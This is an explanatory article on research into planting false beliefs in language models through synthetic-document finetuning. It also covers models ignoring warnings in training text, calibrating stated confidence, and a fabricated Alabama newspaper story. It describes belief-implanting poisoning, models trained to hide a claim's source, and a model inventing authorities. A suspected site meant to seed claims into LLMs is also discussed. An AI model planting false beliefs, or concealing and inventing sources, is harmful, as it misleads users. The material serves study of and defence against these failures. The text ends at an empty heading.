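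A model can repeat a sentence without relying on it, so Wang and colleagues used four tests of increasing difficulty. The first was a multiple-choice question about the false story, the second offered the true and false versions as options, and the third was an open question. In the fourth, the model saw full accounts of both versions and had to reason about which was true. One model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve a physics problem, but picked the correct inverse square law when it saw the two side by side. On the hardest test, belief in the false claims fell steadily as the claims became less plausible.

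### How deep the beliefs go

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked whether planted beliefs behave like ordinary knowledge. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and looked for three signs of real belief.

The researchers checked whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might be asked to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. They also checked whether the belief survived a challenge. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, or had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. Most planted beliefs held up in all of these tests, but some of the most absurd did not. In a related test, letting a reasoning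 model think for up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments) made almost no difference.

Stating the false claim in the prompt had a much shallower effect. The model used the claim in its work but often dropped it when challenged. A model told to pretend that the claim was true also did well on the simple questions but badly when told to scrutinise its answers. The challenges are therefore better evidence of belief than the simple questions, which a model can pass by pretending.

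The last sign was whether the claim resembled knowledge in the model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones, and tested it each time on a claim left out of its training.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the probe detect it? |
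|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No, for every such claim |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Two of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

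Beliefs about plausible events dated after the cutoff were the hardest to tell from real knowledge, presumably because nothing the model had read contradicted them. An invented resignation from last month is one example.

Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false version was often that the event hadn't happened. The model found many of these false versions more plausible even before training, so its high belief scores don't all come from the planted documents. The probe result is better evidence, though it comes from a small model.

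Training also made the model less likely to abstain. Before training, Llama declined to answer about half of the open questions on events after its cutoff, saying it couldn't know, but afterwards it declined only about a fifth. This would have been an improvement if the documents had been true. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents taught models about real events after the cutoff as well as real web pages did, and sometimes better, so a model can apparently learn about a real appointment and an invented one in much the same way.

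### How much text it takes

In Slocum and colleagues' tests, models usually came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. This test didn't include events after the models' knowledge cutoff, which may well need fewer documents. Even so, ten pages reporting an invented resignation are probably far too few to produce much belief in it, though a propaganda network as large as Pravda may publish enough.

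These thresholds may not carry over to ordinary training. Half of the text in the experiments was about a single claim. In a normal training run, the same documents would be a tiny share of the text, mixed with pages that might contradict them. The experiments show the effects of concentrated exposure, but they are a poor guide to how often models pick up false news from the web.

Slocum and colleagues began with poor documents that were vague, contradicted the story in places and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents more realistic did little to strengthen the model's belief in the story, but making them consistent with one another, or having them state the claim more directly, strengthened it a lot. A model can therefore learn something false from a content farm whose pages are obviously machine-made, if those pages all tell the same story.

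### Warnings that training ignores

A careful publisher might repeat a rumour with a warning that it is false. Mayne and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on such text learns the warning along with the rumour, and found an effect they call Negation Neglect. They made up six outrageous claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a Python textbook. For each claim, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, on documents about the claim and asked that copy 50 questions.

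Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* quotes some of the warnings. One notice at the top of a document said that its claims were "entirely false". Others came directly before individual sentences and told the reader not to accept the next claim. They made almost no difference:

| What the model was given | Average belief in the claims |
|---|---|
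| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents that also gave the true facts | 39.9% |
| Training on sentences that denied the claim themselves | 0% and 7% (two claims) |
| The documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |

Models trained on the documents with warnings said Sheeran would easily beat a user who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds, so they had learned to do more than repeat the claim about a medal.

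The wording that worked put the denial inside the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". The 7% overstates how often this failed. It comes from documents about an invented man, which said he was not a dentist. In open answers, the trained model denied that he was one, but it still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank, so it had linked him with the word without quite believing the claim. Naming the real winner, Noah Lyles, alongside the false story also helped, but much less.

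Milder labels also failed to prevent belief. Mayne and colleagues marked documents as fiction, as coming from an unreliable source, or as having only a 3% chance of being true. In a smaller Qwen model, belief rose from 12% to above 97% with each label. The 3% result is the most worrying for reports of uncertain events, because it suggests that a model trained on a newspaper article headed "unconfirmed" may believe the rumour despite the heading. Wording such as "The mayor may have resigned" might work better because the doubt is part of the claim, but the study didn't test this.

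It is only partly clear why models come to believe the claim despite the warnings. The researchers trained a model on documents with warnings while also training it to deny the claim in chats. The model learned to do both, so it could predict the documents without believing the claim. When they dropped the denials and kept training on the documents, the belief soon returned. Gradual training seems to favour storing the claim as true, but it is not obvious why.

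### Does this happen outside the laboratory?

Commenters on the study objected that if models ignored such labels throughout training, they would think Harry Potter was real. The researchers replied that many other pages describe Harry Potter as a series of books, so a model sees the correct account as well as the story. In one of their tests, when half of the documents asserted a claim and half denied it in the same sentence that stated it, the models believed the denials for the most outrageous claims.

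Other commenters blamed the training method. The experiments used LoRA, a form of finetuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights, and they trained intensively on one claim. Slower training on many different claims might teach a model to take warnings into account. Mayne and colleagues got the same result with add-ons of different sizes, but they didn't train a whole model from scratch. A small attempt to teach models the meaning of warnings gave mixed or negative results.

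Retracted scientific papers would be a natural test, because they often stay online with a notice at the top. In rough early checks, models sometimes repeated a retracted paper's conclusions even though they identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. But the training text may also have included the original version and news coverage, so these checks can't show that the models learned the conclusions despite the notice. Negation Neglect is well established in concentrated finetuning but not yet proven in ordinary training. It probably affects beliefs about a minor event more than beliefs about Harry Potter, because few other pages would correct the error.

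*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* found a case where a model did learn that a claim was false. The model was trained on documents stating that "Qwen3" wrongly believes something, such as an error about biochemistry. It often asserted the error when a prompt told it that it was Qwen, but usually didn't when the prompt called it Claude or gave it no name. The documents presented the claim as someone's mistake throughout, which may explain why the model learned that it was false.

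### When training text disagrees

News of a real event usually appears in several versions, so it matters what a model learns from a mixture of them. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training models on text in which varying shares of the statements about a fact were false. When 50% to 100% of those statements were false, more than 55% of the models' answers changed from correct to false. The share of ambiguous answers hardly changed.

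The models' failure to become unsure matters more than their errors. If the text about a fact is evenly split between two claims, a model with no other evidence should become unsure. These models mostly switched to the other answer, and did so abruptly. However, the reported range includes text that is entirely false, where switching is expected, so the result doesn't show how models behaved at an even split. The tests also used facts the models had previously gotten right, not uncertain recent events.

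The models' general performance held up, although their commonsense reasoning got worse. A developer who checked an updated model only on standard benchmarks might therefore miss that it had learned false facts. The changes were concentrated in the later layers, and intervening on the models' internal activity undid at most 56.8% of them.

Training on new facts can also make a model overconfident about others. In the Qwen3 experiments, a model trained on one new fact became more confident about facts it hadn't been trained on, without becoming more accurate. Another experiment taught the model many true facts from 2025. Before training, it refused 36% to 56% of questions about them because of its knowledge cutoff, depending on the prompt. Afterwards it refused at most 6%, except when told to role-play as Qwen. That drop was justified because the model had learned the answers. Unwarranted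 confidence about untrained facts would be most harmful for recent events, where the model should often say it doesn't know.

### The same claim in a prompt

Models treat a doubtful claim differently when they read it in a prompt than when they are trained on it. The documents with warnings produced 88.6% belief after training but only 15.3% when the model read them in its prompt, so the model could understand the warnings.

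A model that acts on a false claim can also say where the claim came from. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false claims in a marked part of the prompt and counted how often a model acted on a claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. The unmodified Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, did this in 9% of its answers to simple questions. On another set of 80 claims, it acted on the claim in 30% of its answers but usually told the user where the claim came from, leaving out the source in only 8%.

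To make a model treat claims in a marked slot as its own knowledge, the researchers trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in the slot before each document. After training on 10,000 claims, the model treated claims it had never seen as its own knowledge 86% of the time, up from 9%. However, even the trained models often attributed claims about events after their knowledge cutoff to the prompt, apparently because they had no knowledge of their own on the subject.

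Claims about events after the cutoff are the easiest for a model to mistake for real knowledge when they appear in training text, because the model has nothing to compare them with. If such a claim appears in a prompt instead, the same lack of knowledge makes the model more likely to say that it is relying on what it was given. An uncertain report is therefore safer in a search result than in training text, provided the answer names the source.

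A model can cite a claim without expressing doubt about it. The forecasting models that Zhang and Stadie tested usually cited the invented event but rarely flagged it as doubtful. Still, an answer that attributes a resignation to one unknown news site lets the user judge the site, which isn't possible when the model answers from memory.

### Can better training data help?

Developers can filter their training text, label it, or train models to handle it differently. The experiments above provide mostly indirect evidence about each approach, and hardly any of them used uncertain reports of recent events.

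Removing duplicates should weaken models' belief in claims that spread word for word, because repetition alone can strengthen a belief. When Slocum and colleagues showed models 2,000 different documents once, the models were usually only starting to believe the claims. When they repeated the same 2,000 documents to match the length of a 40,000-document run, the models believed the more plausible claims about as much as they did after 40,000 different documents. The experiment didn't test removing duplicates from a web archive, and the claims didn't include events after the cutoff.

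Rewriting the text would get around such a filter. Another test, which did include events after the cutoff, used 40,000 paraphrases of a single description. When asked directly, models trained on these asserted the claim about as often as models trained on more varied documents. Variety mainly affected whether models used the claim in other reasoning. A developer would need to recognise rewrites as copies, which is as hard here as when filtering copies from a news stream.

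Labels naming a document's source look less promising so far. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to quote well-known people and institutions, plausible invented ones, or none at all. The changes made no real difference to belief, which counts against the idea that models learn to trust markers of reliable text. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, found that models reading conflicting tables in a prompt clearly preferred information from government offices and newspapers. Models may use a source's name when weighing a claim in a prompt but largely ignore it when learning a claim in training.

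These experiments were not a fair test of attaching web addresses, though, because all the documents in each run supported one claim, so a model had no chance to learn that some sources were right more often than others. Over a full training run, a model could see the same web address on many pages about many subjects and connect it with a record of agreement or error. A better experiment would give many sites different accuracy records, then introduce claims about events after the cutoff and check whether the model believed the accurate sites more. The claims would have to be new because a model could otherwise do well by remembering which ones were true.

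Some evidence suggests that the right kind of label can keep a claim from becoming a general belief. When Sutradhar and Roger trained a model slowly enough, with the claim in the marked slot before each document, the model came to believe claims only when they were in the slot. With faster training, the beliefs also appeared without the claim in the slot. In a short experiment, Mayne and colleagues similarly found that a model didn't adopt a claim at all when a description of it came before each document and the model didn't have to predict that description. A plausible explanation is that a model doesn't need to store a claim it can read just above. A web address might not have this effect, because it reveals much less than a full description.

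None of these experiments varied the dates on documents. The closest was the Qwen3 experiment, which taught the model a set of facts from 2025 and also that its cutoff was October 2024. The model refused slightly more often when the prompt called it Qwen, but learning the facts had a far larger effect than learning the cutoff. Because the facts were all true, the experiment can't show whether dates help a model doubt a false claim about a recent event.

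Training could plausibly teach a model to name its sources, since it can teach a model to omit them. In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on claims without mentioning the prompt, and it mentioned the prompt less. A developer could instead reward the model for mentioning the prompt, along with any rewards for stated confidence. Sutradhar and Roger's test included invented events after the cutoff, but it used small models and put the sources in the prompt.

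A source seen only in training is harder to name, because the model has usually retained the claim but not where it appeared. One of Sutradhar and Roger's trained models invented authorities to support a false claim and dismissed the true account as outdated. Rewarding citations without checking them could encourage more invented sources, so the reward would have to depend on whether the cited page exists and contains the claim.

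## How can a model learn to state the right confidence?

A model that reads one weak report of a takeover may reasonably assign the takeover a probability of 24%. Whether it gives the user that estimate depends largely on what its developers rewarded. They can reward it for abstaining when it is unsure, or for stating a confidence that matches the facts. Both methods require questions with known answers.

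### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is only 10% sure of an answer should still write it down. Similarly, a model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average if it answers and none if it abstains, so abstaining never improves its expected score. Searching the web doesn't remove this incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better on average when the search finds nothing conclusive. The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

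On a yes-or-no question, the same scoring can reward a flat denial. If the takeover has a 24% chance of being real, "yes" earns 0.24 points on average and "no" earns 0.76, so the model scores best by saying that the takeover didn't happen.

Kalai and colleagues propose charging for mistakes. A right answer still earns one point and abstaining earns zero, but a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence the examiner wants before the model answers. The expected score for answering is

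$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper's figure of 2 is a slip), and the expected score is $4p - 3$. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. In the takeover example, "no" has a 76% chance of being right, so it is just worth saying. If $t$ were 0.9, a wrong answer would lose 9 points, "no" would lose 1.4 points on average, and the model should abstain.

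The researchers want each question to state its threshold, since the threshold determines how cautious a model should be. A tester can then vary the threshold and check whether the model starts abstaining at the right point, without asking it for a number. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt the penalty. If only a few specialised tests did so, developers would still lose points on the main leaderboards by making their models cautious.

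Kalai and colleagues also explain why models are especially likely to make up answers about rarely mentioned facts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict the next word should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The name of a small firm's new finance chief is a similar kind of fact.

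Penalizing wrong answers trains a model to abstain when it is unsure, but abstaining can hide a useful probability estimate. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, a model should abstain whether it thinks the takeover is 30% or 70% likely, and someone deciding whether to telephone the company would want to know which.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, penalises wrong answers in a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

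$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

In late 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google's models did far better. The company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model.

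A rate of 50% doesn't mean half of a model's answers are wrong. The firm's net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Opus 5.5's score of 48 implies it got about 65% of all questions right and 17% wrong. Carbon's 54 implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Opus seems able to answer somewhat more questions correctly, and seems to guess much more often on the rest.

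Developers can bring the rate down quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy, so the higher figure for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that the problem got worse.

These rates are weak evidence of how a model handles doubtful news. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* describes the original test's 6,000 questions as derived from authoritative academic and industry sources, so they should have settled answers. Stated confidence doesn't affect the rate, and a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. Argon's 4% shows that it usually declines instead of guessing, but not whether it would believe an invented resignation on a web page or deny a real one.

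### Rewarding an honest number

A developer who wants the model to say "24%" needs a reward that is highest when the number is honest. The squared error used in the Brier score has this property. If a claim is true with probability $p$ and the model states $q$, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model's choice of $q$ affects only the first term, which is smallest when $q = p$. For the takeover, the average penalty is 0.18 for stating 24%, 0.24 for stating 0%, and 0.62 for stating 90%.

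The more obvious penalty, the plain distance between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome, would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence. For the takeover, the average penalty is $0.24 + 0.52q$, which is lowest at $q = 0$, so the model would learn to rule the takeover out. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting the probability you actually believe gives the best expected score, as it does with squared error.

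Squared error alone leaves a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. Asked who a firm's new finance chief is, a model could name a cartoon character, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With honest confidence, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This is 0 for a deliberately wrong answer and grows with the chance of being right, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer with an honest confidence.

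Some other proper scoring rules would fail here. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 24% chance of being right, stated with 24% confidence, would average −0.31, so the model would score higher by giving a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works if the penalty for a confident mistake has a limit, as it does with squared error.

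They used this reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. In the table, lower calibration error is better, and an AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

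| Training | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

When the model is trained with the ordinary reward, which counts only right answers, its calibration error of 0.37 equals its share of wrong answers, as it would if the model claimed near-certainty every time. Adding the confidence term to the reward almost eliminated this error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A prompt couldn't replace this training, because when Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

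They also tried a variant for mathematics that began with 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty. On other subjects, it had a lower calibration error than the version without the examples (0.18 against 0.25) but was less accurate (43.8% against 50.9%). Developers therefore have to track accuracy as well as calibration.

The result on other question sets was weaker than on HotpotQA. An error of 0.21 means that stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. On unfamiliar subjects, the model also sometimes assigned confidences totaling more than 100% to answers that contradicted each other.

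The training questions also pose a problem for news because the model's uncertainty came from missing paragraphs, not false ones. The model could do well by noticing that some of the evidence was missing. An invented takeover report answers the question completely, so there is no missing evidence to notice.

### When the passages are wrong

*NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes false passages in its training. The researchers first tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions, giving them passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Every model's average calibration error was above 0.4. To find out why, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write three kinds of bad passage. Irrelevant passages were off topic. Related passages shared a person, a relationship or a theme with the question but didn't answer it. Counterfactual passages gave a specific wrong answer.

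Two of the models were then given a good passage, either alone or with two bad ones of the same kind. Counterfactual passages damaged calibration most. With these, the models picked one of the conflicting answers and stated about as much confidence as they had with the good passage alone. Related and irrelevant passages made the models more confident, although they added no evidence. Irrelevant passages also did more than related ones to weaken the models' ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A search that returns one useful page and several useless ones could therefore make a model more confident than the useful page alone would.

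Liu and colleagues wrote three rules for a better response. The model should ignore irrelevant passages, answer from what it learned in training if passages contradict one another, and do the same if no passage helps.

The training examples used HotpotQA questions, each with three passages. Some sets had a good passage and at least one counterfactual passage, others had a good passage and related or irrelevant ones, and the rest had no useful passage. The model to be trained wrote 16 responses to each question. In each response, it judged every passage, judged whether the set pointed to one answer, applied the rules, and stated an answer and a confidence.

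Software discarded responses that it couldn't parse, or that misjudged the passages or skipped the rules. For each question, it then kept the response whose confidence had the smallest squared error. The researchers matched the questions across models and balanced the three kinds of set, which left 1,945 examples for each model out of 96,000 responses. They then finetuned each model on its own examples.

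The table shows calibration error averaged over the four models. In the second column, the passages came from a real search of Wikipedia.

| Method | Written passages | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Prompt containing the rules | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Training on answers and confidences only | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| NOVA training | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Training on the answers and confidences without the reasoning brought no improvement on average, so the models seem to have benefited from practice in judging passages. NOVA also kept or improved accuracy in three of the four models. But Liu and colleagues cite calibration errors above 0.25 as unsatisfactory, and 0.30 is still too high.

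The method may have worked less well because of how the software chose examples. If a model answers a question correctly in 10 of 16 attempts, its confidence should be about 63%. But the response with the smallest squared error is a right answer with the highest stated confidence, so choosing examples after the answers have been checked favours confidences close to 100% and 0%. Damani and colleagues avoid this problem because their reward counts every attempt, including confident mistakes.

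NOVA's rules suit encyclopaedic facts better than news. If one page reports that a county official has resigned and another denies it, a model can't settle the matter from memory, because both pages are newer than its training data. Relying on memory could lead the model to answer confidently that the official is still in office. It would do better to compare the two sources and lower its confidence.

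The training sets also leave out the case that matters most for minor events, a false report that no other passage contradicts. A counterfactual passage always appears alongside a good one, so when the passages contain only one answer, that answer is right. A model could learn that an uncontradicted report is true. To prevent that, a developer would have to add sets in which the only passage that answers the question is false, and others in which the only such passage looks similar but is true.

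### From a number to words

Many people would rather read "probably" than "70%", but one reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 85%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose such words by retrieving hedging phrases, not evidence.

The method first estimates how confident the model is. One option is to have three small language models, standing in for human readers, rate how confident the answer sounds. Another is to ask the model the question 20 times and count how many answers agree in meaning. Because readers' ratings and repeated answers vary, the method represents confidence as a distribution with mean $\mu$.

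The next step corrects the average with a curve:

$$\mu' = \sigma\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\big)$$

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, and $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability. The researchers fit the numbers $w$ and $b$ to questions with known answers. If the fit gave $w = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, for example, an average of 90% would become 52%.

Finally, the software picks the five hedging phrases whose spread of confidence ratings best fits the corrected value, and another model uses them to rewrite the answer. To get these ratings, Yeh and colleagues collected hedging phrases from three large models, inserted each one into statements that nobody could verify, and had the model readers rate how confident the results sounded.

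In tests on five models and three question sets, counting agreement among repeated answers worked best as the starting estimate. It cut the calibration error of the final wording by 45% to 59% when the researchers fitted and tested the curve on the same question set. When they fitted it on a different set, the error still fell in every combination. The method also did better than asking a model to hedge and than giving the rewriting model the target confidence without any phrases.

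The readers in these tests were language models, so the results are only indirect evidence about people, although the researchers compared the models' ratings with human ratings. The same three models both rated the phrases and judged the final answers, which may make the method look better than it is.

The larger difficulty for news is the starting estimate. If a search returns a made-up report of a resignation and a model reads it 20 times, the model may well give the same answer each time, and the method would count this agreement as a sign of confidence. Its correction curve lowers the confidence of every answer with that level of agreement by the same amount, whether the answer comes from a court filing or a content farm. The method can help a model express a sound judgement about a page, but the model has to reach that judgement some other way.

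### Calibration on trivia and calibration on news

A model may be unsure of a trivia answer because it barely remembers the fact. With practice, it can learn how often its faint memories are right. It has no memory of an event after its training cutoff, so its confidence has to depend on how often pages like the one it is reading are right. Practice on trivia teaches it little about how reliable such pages are. In Damani and colleagues' work, calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 when only the question set changed, and moving from trivia to weakly reported events is probably a bigger change.

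A model can practise on a mix of real and invented news reports, since developers know at once which are which. But the mix sets the model's prior. Suppose half the training reports are invented, and the model learns to give one kind of report an 80% chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1. If only a tenth of reports on the live web are invented, the odds should be nine times as high, which gives 97%. If nine-tenths are invented, the probability should be only 31%. A developer therefore needs an estimate of how common invented reports are on the live web. Reports written for training may also have a distinctive style, which the model could learn to recognise instead of weighing the evidence.

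Claims from the real web avoid both problems, but it can take months to learn whether they were true. A developer could save a claim in March, along with everything a search returned that day, and check in September whether it was true. The model would read only the March pages and state its confidence in the claim, and its reward would depend on what the developer found in September. The delay doesn't affect the derivation of the squared-error penalty, so the model would still maximize its expected reward by reporting its actual confidence.

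The model's training data must end before March, or the model may remember the outcome. The saved pages must be the originals, since a later correction would reveal the outcome. The outcome should come from a primary record, such as a company filing or council minutes. If it came from later web coverage, ten copies of an invented story could count as confirmation, and training would reward the model for believing copies.

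The developer also needs many claims, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a confidence was right. A model that gives a takeover a 24% probability receives a penalty of 0.58 if the deal is real, even if 24% was the best possible reading of the evidence. Only the average over many similar claims shows whether its confidence should have been higher. The web will also have changed by September. If many new content farms have made a certain kind of page less reliable, a model trained on the March claims will trust such pages too much.

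### Claims that nobody ever settles

Many weakly reported claims never get an outcome at all. A real funding round usually leaves some trace, such as a filing or a later interview, whereas an invented one may simply disappear from view. If the developer trains only on claims with known outcomes, the model learns how often *those* claims are true:

$$\text{odds among settled claims} = \text{odds among all claims} \times \frac{P(\text{settled if true})}{P(\text{settled if false})}$$

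Suppose that 400 of 1,000 funding reports on little-known sites are true. Records eventually confirm 80% of the true ones, and somebody exposes 10% of the false ones. That leaves 320 confirmed and 60 exposed, so 84% of the settled reports are true. A model trained on the settled reports would learn to assign 84% confidence when the right figure is 40%, and a test on settled reports would show perfect calibration.

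Counting every unsettled claim as false causes the opposite error, which is worst where records are poor. The second column of the table assumes that records confirm only 20% of true reports, as might happen with small firms in places without a local newspaper.

| How the developer treats unsettled claims | Good records | Poor records |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 84% | 57% |
| Counts them as false | 32% | 8% |
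| Correct answer | 40% | 40% |

A model trained to say 8% would reject real events mainly because nobody had recorded them. It would make this mistake most often for the towns and languages that already get the least coverage.

Waiting longer helps only if the missing outcomes eventually arrive. With good records, 620 of the 1,000 reports stay unsettled, so the share of reports that are true could be anywhere from 32% to 94%. A better plan is to pick 100 of the reports at random and pay researchers to telephone the companies. If they find that 38 are true and 57 are false and can't settle the other 5, between 38% and 43% of the sample is true. Chance variation adds about 10 percentage points either way, but the range is still far narrower than the one from the known outcomes alone.

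The developer can also use the sample to correct the larger set. If the sample shows that true reports are eight times as likely as false ones to reach an outcome, the developer can give each exposed report eight times the weight of each confirmed one. The 60 exposed reports then count as 480, against 320 confirmed ones, which brings the share of true reports back to 40%. The right weight will differ between claims about listed companies and claims about village councils, for example, so each kind of claim needs its own sample.

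Public records can show whether some claims are true or false. If the law requires a company to register a new director within a fixed period, the lack of an entry after the deadline is good evidence that the appointment never took place. A developer could check many such claims with little effort and train a model on the results. But people who invent stories may avoid subjects that anyone can look up, so a model trained on company registers could be too trusting of a report about a private quarrel or a small donation.

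## What should a model with web search do with such a claim?

Even a well-trained model has to find out where a claim came from. On 25 June 2026, a website called The Editorial reported that a media company had bought 47 weekly newspapers in Alabama, replaced their reporters with AI, and closed them after readers and advertisers left. Many people shared the story, but BirminghamWatch's *Another phony story. But (surprise!) some people still trust the media* (2026) explains that it was false. A model that searched in the first few days might have found only the article, social media posts linking to it, and a blog that repeated it.

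The following procedure would have given the model good reasons to doubt the story:

| Step | Reason | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Find today's date | Shows how much the model's memory could have missed | Almost none |
| Search if the claim could be newer than the training cutoff | Memory can't settle it | Time, computing power and exposure to invented pages |
| Trace each page to its origin | A rewrite is no better than its source | More pages to read, many of which name no source |
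| Group copies | Ten copies are one report | A wrong grouping hides a real confirmation |
| Look for a primary record | It may settle the claim without any news site | Records are often private, late or offline |
| Ask who would have reported a true event | Shows how much their silence matters | Requires a realistic idea of local coverage |
| Consider what the source gains by lying, and loses if caught | Affects how often it would report something false | An interested party may be the only witness |
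| State the claim, its source and a confidence | Lets the user judge the source too | Repeats a claim that may be false |
| Say what would settle it | Tells the user where to look | A longer answer |
| Check again later | Records and corrections take time | A chatbot rarely gets to reopen a conversation |

How much checking is worth doing depends on what the user might do with the answer. Someone about to invest in a company needs the primary record, while someone settling a bet may only need to know that the claim comes from one obscure site.

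### The 47 newspapers

The article said the newspapers had closed about two years earlier. If they had, training text that ran into 2026 might include reports of the closures, so a model's failure to recall them is slight evidence against the story. It would not be evidence if the papers had supposedly closed the week before.

The blog post, *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*, linked to The Editorial and added opinions about local news but no reporting on the closures. A model that followed the link would have counted the two as one report. The post quotes a passage about a retired teacher in a town of 1,800 people who prints a newsletter at home for 73 subscribers. Such details make a story sound well reported, but they are most useful as things the model can look up.

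The newspapers themselves were the best place to check. The story said that all 47 had closed, so finding one clearly still in business was enough to disprove it. The Shelby County Reporter still belonged to its real owner, Boone Newsmedia. Two days after the story appeared, the Alabama Press Association gave the paper the prize for general excellence in its class, as it had in each of the previous 19 years. A working website alone would be weaker evidence, since content farms revive the names of dead newspapers. After a reader pointed out the problem, the blogger added a correction, noting that "some of the newsrooms listed still appear to exist".

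If 47 newspapers had closed, staff, advertisers, printers and readers in dozens of towns would also have noticed, and two years is plenty of time for someone to write about it. A model shouldn't accept the headline's explanation for the lack of other coverage, that "No One Noticed", when it comes from the only source making the claim.

The motive is unclear. In a follow-up post, *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial*, the blogger suggests that the site aimed to plant China-friendly claims in language models. Most of its articles were about subjects such as Taiwan and Chinese interests in Africa. On this theory, the stories about journalism were meant to attract links from journalists, which would make the site look trustworthy. The blogger admits that this may be wrong. A model doesn't need to know the motive to reject the story, because making up an article is now so easy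 that the lack of an obvious motive is weak evidence of honesty.

The evidence also changed within days. The Editorial took the article down, with a note about "fabricated specifics not supported by sources", and later the whole site disappeared. The blog post kept its original headline and text, with the correction above them. Retrieval software often gives a model only part of a page, so a model could read the original text without the correction. The model should therefore say when it searched, and search again if it is asked again.

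### A proof that anyone can check

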